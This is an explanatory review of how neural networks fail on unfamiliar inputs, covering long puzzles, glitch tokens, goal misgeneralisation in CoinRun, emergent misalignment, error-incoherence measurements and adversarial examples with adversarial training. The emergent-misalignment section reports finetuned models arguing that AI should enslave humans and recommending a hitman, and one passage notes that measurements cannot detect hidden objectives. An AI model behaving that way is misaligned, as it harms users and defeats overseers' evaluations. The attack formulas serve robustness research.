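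Rare mistakes on single moves can make the score collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, completes 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time. At 99% per move, it does so only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a model that always picks its most probable move can still pick a wrong one in a long list.

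Later work shows that the slips are concentrated in a few moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n checkers swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, with no record of earlier moves. On Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time at n = 15. A majority vote over repeated attempts can't fix these moves. The hard moves differed from model to model, so the puzzle alone didn't determine which moves were hard.

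Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its attempts disagreed, and combined the results. GPT-5.2 solved every 255-move puzzle this way and 80% of the 323-move ones. The 2025 models had mostly failed on the same puzzle at 24 moves, but Shojaee and colleagues had asked them for the whole solution in one reply, so the two tests are not equivalent. Still, a method that only combines the model's own attempts could not have succeeded if the model had been producing nonsense.

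Splitting up the work doesn't always help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a model that made its Hanoi moves one at a time in a simulated puzzle and saw the position after each move. This did not delay the collapse in its performance. Newer models have in turn overtaken GPT-5.2, so neither result establishes where the limit is at the end of 2026.

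### Games without instructions

In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI tests, a model sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second. The third version consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, the highest score at the time.

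Failures on the third version are easier to interpret because the models explain their moves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model, settled on a false theory about a timer in one game and spent its opening moves clicking based on that theory. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but failed to act on it. The Decoder reports that it mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. These are plausible mistakes in which the models fell back on something familiar, much as the letter models fell back on "rotate, then shift".

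### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a language model behave strangely, are the best evidence that an ordinary-looking input can produce nonsense. *GlitchProber* (2024) reports that LessWrong users first explored them in the early models GPT-2 and GPT-J, with strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd". *GlitchMiner* (2024) lists repetitive, nonsensical and completely unrelated replies among the symptoms.

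The cause is a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and the text used to train the language model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller body of text. Suppose a username appears thousands of times in that text. The tokenizer makes it a single token, and the model represents it with a list of numbers called an embedding. If the username then hardly ever appears in the model's own training text, gradient descent barely adjusts those numbers, and they stay close to their random starting values. The network then receives an input unlike anything it has learned to process, even though the word looks harmless to a reader.

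A token can also go untrained because it is only an intermediate step in building a longer one. Most tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter ones. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", which one tokenizer creates on the way to "Infrastructure". Because merging normally continues to the full word, "rastructure" rarely appears by itself in the model's input.

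Tang and colleagues show that the problem persists. They tested every token in ten open models, several of them released in 2026, by asking the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one test on 12% to 20% of its vocabulary. But miscounting letters is hardly bizarre behaviour. Each model failed to repeat about 7–10% of its tokens exactly, and even some of those failures were minor copying errors. In their main example, a model asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, described a game about building forts, which was wrong but coherent. It answered correctly when there was a space between "fort" and "awesome".

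Their repair also supports the explanation. Without changing the model, they fed it the same text as a different sequence of tokens, chosen separately for each glitch token from ones the model handled well. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, so the rest of the network could evidently handle the text once it was split into familiar tokens. But undoing the last merge fixed only about 40% in the three models where they tried it, so poor training of that one token can't fully explain the failures.

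In the LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), the author sent Claude Opus 5 the words "see the below" followed by a dash. The model often replied with fluent text that nobody had requested, as if completing the user's unfinished message. Tang and colleagues also cite this post as evidence that the model has glitch tokens, but it describes something else. Every word in the prompt is common, and the message is unusual because it stops where a document should begin.

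The hobbyist blog Austin's Nerdy Things tested a related prompt in more detail in *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), with Claude running most of the tests. It reports that a message of three unspaced dashes, which mark a dividing line in a common text format, often produced whole essays and short stories, while two dashes produced a note that the message seemed to be empty. Without background instructions, the model responded to three dashes with an unrequested document in 7 to 10 of every 12 attempts. It did so in none of 24 attempts when one added line told it that it was chatting with a user.

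One run did degenerate. The model drafted a suitable two-sentence reply, then wrote line after line of "Done.", "Final." and "Answer.", including 27 lines of "Done." After about 4,000 characters of this, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the reply it had drafted at the start.

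## Consistent and inconsistent wrong behaviour

A single wrong answer is rarely enough to tell whether a model is following the wrong rule or no rule. When the letter model rotated and then shifted instead of rotating twice, its answer, HFCU, looked like random letters. The difference shows up over many attempts or a long series of actions, so some of the clearest evidence comes from video games.

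### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, a player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills on OOD inputs but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

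In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because a player heading right often runs into the coin by accident. Without this comparison, the agent's score could be mistaken for partial success. In one screenshot, the trained agent is jumping against the end wall with the coin behind it.

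Langosco and colleagues also checked which wrong goal the agent had learned. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal was to move right, not to reach the wall. A separate part of the trained system estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

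The reward was correct, so this is a different problem from training on a flawed score. In every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur only if the training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some other goal correlates with the intended one in training but not later. They expect agents to learn the other goal when it is easier to learn.

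This kind of failure can be repaired. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that proposed two candidate goals after the agent had explored the new levels without reward. After a person picked the right goal and the agent trained on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

### When behaviour counts as goal-directed

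*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term in a way that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour instead fits some other goal that would also have explained its behaviour in training. "Capable" provisionally means that a little tuning would get the model to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or to want anything.

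One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed it, and was penalised repeatedly. Following the wrong partner was much worse than getting stuck, because standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

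A consistent rule can also produce output that looks absurd. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknown letters and then added them. When they gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, it asked "What's 6?" and, once told, correctly answered 8. Across many sums, Gopher followed the same rule of asking the user at least one question before answering.

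Langosco and colleagues propose a numerical test to distinguish consistent from inconsistent wrong behaviour. It compares how probable an agent's path through the environment would be if the agent were pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed set of reactions with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that headed for the goal's old location, and 6.7% to one that had memorised a route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and someone must list the possible goals in advance.

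### A change of character after narrow training

Finetuning can change a language model's behaviour far beyond the task in the finetuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

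Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They finetuned a model on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. For the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Finetuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did finetuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself. Finetuning on number sequences full of figures such as 666 and 911 had a similar effect.

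The answers are coherent and relevant to the questions, even when they are harmful. For example, one answer to a user who had had enough of their husband was to hire a hitman. The harmful answers seem to fit a villain's character, but Betley and colleagues describe the harm as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". Most of GPT-4o's answers to the same questions were not misaligned.

The reported rates also leave out some nonsense, because the researchers used a second model to discard incoherent answers before counting. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes finetuning datasets that produce misaligned models whose answers are 99% coherent, compared with 67% for earlier models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the usual tests can mistake lost ability for misalignment. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, along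 with ability and coherence, in eight models finetuned on thirteen datasets. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in very different ways. Models finetuned on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so finetuning on those prompts was not enough to cause it.

Researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads. One explanation is that the network has internal features for types of character, and that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" which then appears in other contexts. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that gradient descent favours a general solution like this because it is more stable and more efficient than one confined to the training task. A research update with nearly the same title, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports preventing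 the spread by penalising KL divergence from the original model's behaviour in other domains, which produced models that gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on its own combination of data and models, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

The effect may also be less robust than the early papers implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to return to normal after a few good examples. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

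Emergent misalignment doesn't increase as prompts become less like the finetuning data. Betley and colleagues found more of it when they asked for answers formatted as Python code, like the insecure-code examples, and the number-trained model was also worst when the questions looked most like its training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises related experiments in which, after later training on harmless data, the misalignment no longer appeared on general tests but remained intact on prompts resembling the original training data. If the models were drifting into nonsense, their output would be worst on the least familiar prompts.

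### Does competence fail along with the intended behaviour?

The forum post *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* conjectures that models will become useless before they become dangerous. It suggests that if an agent trained with a well-chosen loss is too far from its training distribution to behave as intended, it will also be too far to behave intelligently. The post builds on a remark by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that gradient descent can only make a part of a model intelligent if that part does something during training. On this view, a harmful failure has to rely on parts of the model that were already active during training.

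The CoinRun result contradicts the conjecture because moving the coin stopped the agent behaving as intended, yet it still played competently. The conjecture counts a change as "too far" if the agent stops behaving as intended, so moving the coin qualifies, even though the resulting level looks much like any other and could be considered only slightly out of distribution. The result of changing the picture's contrast fits the conjecture, and Langosco and colleagues use it as their example of an agent losing its skills. In the spheres game, the agent likewise lost its skills when its view was turned upside down, but stayed competent when it followed a misleading partner.

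The result depends on which features of the input change. Moving the coin leaves the obstacles in place, so the agent can still see them and jump over them. More generally, according to a reply to the forum post, the patterns a model's good behaviour relies on may break down before the ones its abilities rely on. This order isn't guaranteed, and in the contrast test both failed together.

These cases do not contradict Christiano's narrower remark, because the CoinRun agent had practised running and jumping in every training level. Another reply rejects the conjecture but keeps this part of it. On that view, any working machinery must already be doing something on the training distribution, but may serve a different goal elsewhere. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives this view some indirect support. In its experiments on artificial tasks, misalignment spread further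 from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned badly. However, the experiments measured how widely the misalignment spread, not how skilful the misaligned answers were.

Emergent misalignment is a weaker test of the conjecture because the conjecture assumes that the training loss favours what the designers want, and Betley and colleagues deliberately trained their models to do something bad. Their result still shows that a model can lose its good behaviour while remaining fluent.

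### Splitting error into bias and variance

CoinRun and the spheres show that both kinds of failure happen, but not how common each is in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving a model the same task many times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the total:

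error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question with four options 100 times, and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between A and B is 1 + 1 = 2. If the model always answers B, its average answer is also B, so bias², the squared distance from the average answer to A, is 2 and the variance is 0. If the model spreads its answers evenly over B, C and D, its average is about (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is closer to A than any single wrong answer is. Bias² falls to about 1.33, and the variance makes up the other 0.67.

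| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B 100 times | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| B 34, C 33, D 33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 33% |
| A 90, B 4, C 3, D 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 93% |

The first two models are wrong every time, but only the first is consistent. The third is right 90% of the time but has by far the highest incoherence, because its few mistakes are scattered. Incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can rise while the total falls, and a high value doesn't mean that a model is erratic overall. Hägele and colleagues' main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of the measure based on KL divergence, which gives different percentages, but they report the same overall pattern with squared error.

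They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled three answers to each. The model stayed fixed, so the randomness came from the prompt and the sampling.

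On all these tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the options and a long one to any of them, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

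Unlike letting a model run on by itself, giving it a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more reliably. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging n answers divided the variance by n and left the bias unchanged. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

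The effect of scale was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger transformers reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that their aim at the right point improved faster than the steadiness of their path to it.

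### The dispute over what the study shows

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". By the paper's measure, a very capable model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that the capable model would still be the safer kind, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. Hägele and colleagues accepted that the word had caused confusion and now write "error incoherence" in their revised blog post.

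The critic's post also argues that the results on scale are mixed at best and that the paper overemphasises the cases where larger models were less consistent. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The revised blog post fairly describes the relationship as "inconsistent". The critic adds that the smaller models in the experiment with small transformers had a large bias because they lacked ability, so the experiment reveals little about capable models with a wrong goal.

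Some commenters found the main result trivial, since models make more slips on harder tasks and nobody would expect a wrong goal to become more common there. This is a reasonable point about task length, but it wouldn't explain a rise with model size on a fixed set of questions. Another objection is that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. This doesn't undermine the study's measurements, because its benchmarks have fixed right answers, but it would matter for anyone using the same measure on negotiations or games.

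One commenter defended the study by connecting it to CoinRun. If a model's skills hold up in new situations better than its intended goal does, its failures should be consistent, as the CoinRun agent's were. If its skills fail too, its failures should be more scattered. A high share of variance would then be evidence against the CoinRun pattern in language models. But these measurements would not detect a wrong goal that a model hid during testing, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure little about hidden objectives.

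The tasks are also not clearly out of distribution, even though they are hard. A difficult chemistry question can closely resemble the text a model trained on, and the study did not measure how far its questions lay from the training data. The results link inconsistency to long reasoning, but they do not show whether models become less consistent as inputs become less familiar. Inconsistent answers are not necessarily meaningless either, because a model that picks B on one attempt and C on the next may have given a readable argument for each.

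## Inputs found by searching against a network

Searching for a particular network's worst mistakes can find errors that ordinary inputs almost never cause, often on inputs very close to an image that the network labels correctly. Nobody chose the re-collected photographs or the longer puzzles this way.

### Turning the gradient on the input

An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses the slope of the loss for each pixel to change the image so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a version with a single step, which moves every pixel by the same small amount ε:

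new pixel = old pixel + ε × sign(slope of the loss for that pixel)

Researchers call an ordinary image with a small change of this kind an adversarial example.

Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. For example, a linear score might add up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. If the inputs are random numbers of about size 1, half of them negative, the products mostly cancel, and the score is typically about 100 (the square root of 10,000) away from zero. Shifting each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises every product by 0.01. These increases don't cancel, so the score rises by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is as much as its typical size. Shifts of 0.01 in random directions would move it by only about 1. With 100 inputs instead of 10,000, the typical score would be 10 and the aligned shifts would add only 1.

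Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason: units such as ReLUs make them behave almost linearly over short distances. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, one step with ε = 0.25 made a network mislabel 89.4% of the test images with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people could still read the digits. For a photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, changed the label.

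Radial basis function networks use a different kind of unit, which responds strongly only near particular points, so they give low confidence everywhere else. One such network still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. These networks generalise poorly, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well by gradient descent. They conclude that models that are easy to train are also easy to mislead by altering their inputs.

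### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran a search that didn't start from a photograph. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a collection of images and kept a new image whenever the network assigned it a label with more confidence than any earlier image had received for that label. When every pixel could vary separately, the results looked like television static, yet a digit classifier labelled them with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 rounds.

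AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its thousand labels was only 21.59%, although images for 45 of the labels reached at least 99%. When the researchers instead built the images from formulas that favour symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. These images were abstract patterns that people would not have matched to the labels.

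The search had found fragments of real evidence for each label and repeated them without the rest of the object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to images of this general kind, and they did well above chance on most of them.

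Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier learns only boundaries between classes. The boundaries divide up all possible images, so the region labelled "starfish" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of starfish. The classifier can label an image deep inside the region with very high confidence even if the image resembles nothing in the training data.

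Nguyen and colleagues also tried to repair the networks by adding an extra label for fooling images and retraining. On ImageNet, the median confidence that a new search reached fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On digits, the search still reached 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. They suspect that their patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that a long search is often unnecessary. They gave a digit classifier random noise, and it assigned some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The noise included values that no valid image can contain, which probably helps explain why these figures are much higher than those Hein and colleagues measured. The digit 5 accounted for 45.3% of the false detections, and 8 for none. Training removed the errors on plain noise, but noise changed by a single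 gradient step could still fool the network.

### Predictive patterns that people don't use

The linear explanation accounts for how small changes add up, but not for why the weights point in directions that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these directions carry real information about the label. They define a feature as any number computed from an image. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of

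y × f(image)

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each image. A faint texture might be useful without being robustly useful, because a small change can reverse it. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two.

They tested this by training a new network only on images whose labels mostly look wrong to a person. To make these images, they took a picture of a dog, for example, picked another class at random, such as "cat", and changed the pixels slightly until a standard classifier classified it as "cat". They then labelled the picture "cat" and did the same to the rest of the training set. After training the new network on these pictures, they tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

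| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same new class for every picture of a given class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get about 10% on CIFAR-10. One objection is that the changes might have added a little visible evidence of the new class, and a follow-up analysis found that they had added a small amount. The last row is a good answer to this objection because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible content will call ordinary dogs cats, which should lower its accuracy.

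Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network. Ordinary training on it produced a classifier that resisted attack considerably. Their account explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. Architectures that learned more from the altered pictures were more easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

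If this is right, many adversarial examples are closer to coherent misgeneralisation than to nonsense, because the network is applying a rule that works on ordinary photographs to an image in which someone has altered the features that rule relies on. This can't be the whole explanation. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

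### Errors too rare for random testing

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on fragile features. They studied an artificial task in which a network has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The same task would be trivial in three dimensions.

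They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere, and it made no errors. They then searched for errors with gradient steps, returning to the sphere after each step so that every point they tried was a valid input. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors an average of 0.18 away. The two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

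High-dimensional geometry makes this possible. Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one chooses to draw the equator. If a network's errors form a cap around one pole, even a cap covering 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, so most points are close to it. The mathematicians Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman had proved that no other arrangement of errors covering the same area keeps them farther away on average, and Gilmer and colleagues use this result to derive a limit. In n dimensions, with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

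Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. An error rate of one in 10 million gives about 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. The networks they trained came close to this limit, even though the architectures were very different.

The theorem applies only to networks that make some errors, and one network made none when trained on an unlimited supply of points. It used squared values instead of ReLUs, so its boundary was always a stretched sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues could check directly that it was perfect, with no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only a million points, it again made no errors in random testing, but its boundary was wrong along most directions.

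They also started this kind of network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss continued to fall, but after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared. Gradient descent moved the network away from a perfect boundary because the loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and extremely rare errors barely raise it.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

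By the sphere theorem, any classifier that makes some errors on data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere has adversarial examples, however it was trained. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves the related result that nearly every point of a class lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, if the class takes up enough of the space.

Real images probably don't meet these conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a much lower-dimensional surface, and that distances between pixel values do not match how similar images look to people. Gilmer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on real handwritten digits and found an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error. But they could construct a hypothetical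 set of errors covering 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, so the error rate alone did not force the errors to be so close.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from the idea that data lie on a low-dimensional surface. A classifier can be right on the surface and wrong just off it, and the more directions lead off the surface, the more places there are for such errors. Errors can also occur on the surface, as all of them did in the sphere experiment. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some classifiers are robust if the training examples cover the surface densely enough. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that, even for the spheres, a method based on distances between points gives an almost perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

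Mądry, Makelov and colleagues note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can recover the right label from that grey image, so failing to do so is not evidence of a fault in the network.

### Training against the search

Mądry and colleagues made robustness part of the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within a permitted set of changes δ:

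minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(image + δ, label) ]

For each batch of images, the training program first takes several gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, keeping each pixel within the limit. It then takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Adding random noise of the same size works much less well, because the effects of random pixel changes on the loss mostly cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit networks on noisy images, the networks misclassified at least 86% of adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for a larger network trained on adversarial examples.

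Defenses against these attacks have improved substantially on photographs but remain incomplete. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images and under attack, where the attack can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust of 98 published models | 93.6% | 75.3% |
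| ImageNet, Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The second row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared ordinary classifiers with 186 models from 2024 or earlier listed on RobustBench, a public ranking. The third comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The newer figures use a stronger standard attack than the 2017 one, so the improvement on CIFAR-10 is probably larger than it looks. Attack strength matters because many early defences only appeared to work. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with the stronger attack, the reported robustness of most was more than 10 percentage points too high.

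Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could compare every robust model with a standard one of the same or closely related design, the robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Robust networks also need to be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. This is degeneration to a constant, but it happened because the networks were too small, and a larger network avoided it.

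More data and computing power also help. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used both, along with better synthetic training images, to reach 73.71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. It also predicts that this accuracy will level off below 100%. People failed to classify many of the altered images that its best network got wrong. The attack had changed what those images show, so their original labels were no longer a fair standard.

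The protection mainly covers the kinds of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit network was accurate for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that there can be a trade-off between protection against changes that are small by one measure, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and protection against changes that are small by another, such as total distance. *Auto-ART* also cites a test of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the worst of these.

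### What a search finds in a robust network

Adversarial training also changes the images produced by searching for a high class score. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, started from blurry random images with roughly the colours and layout of a class, then adjusted the pixels by gradient steps to raise the class score. With a robust classifier, this produced recognisable pictures of a dog or a bird, although the network had not been trained to generate images. The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet.

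The pictures were recognisable but not fully realistic. They scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, while BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. On a measure of how closely a set of images matches real photographs, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers, so the Inception Score probably overstates their quality.

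The starting images already contained some information about the class, which made the task easier than starting from nothing. Even so, the contrast with the fooling images is strong evidence that maximising a network's score doesn't have to produce noise. The outcome depends on which features the network has learned to use. In one of the experiments on turning horses into zebras, a robust classifier had learned to rely on the background, and the method failed to change the animals properly.

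Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people respond to the same changes. They altered photographs to make a network change its answer, then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. They limited the total change to a distance of 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly, a change of 30 would shift each colour value by about 8% of its range.

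Image changes designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed against a robust network made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. People chose the target 70% of the time when the search began from random noise, so the effect did not depend on a helpful starting image, though for some categories these pictures were often unconvincing. The changes still had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect the networks.

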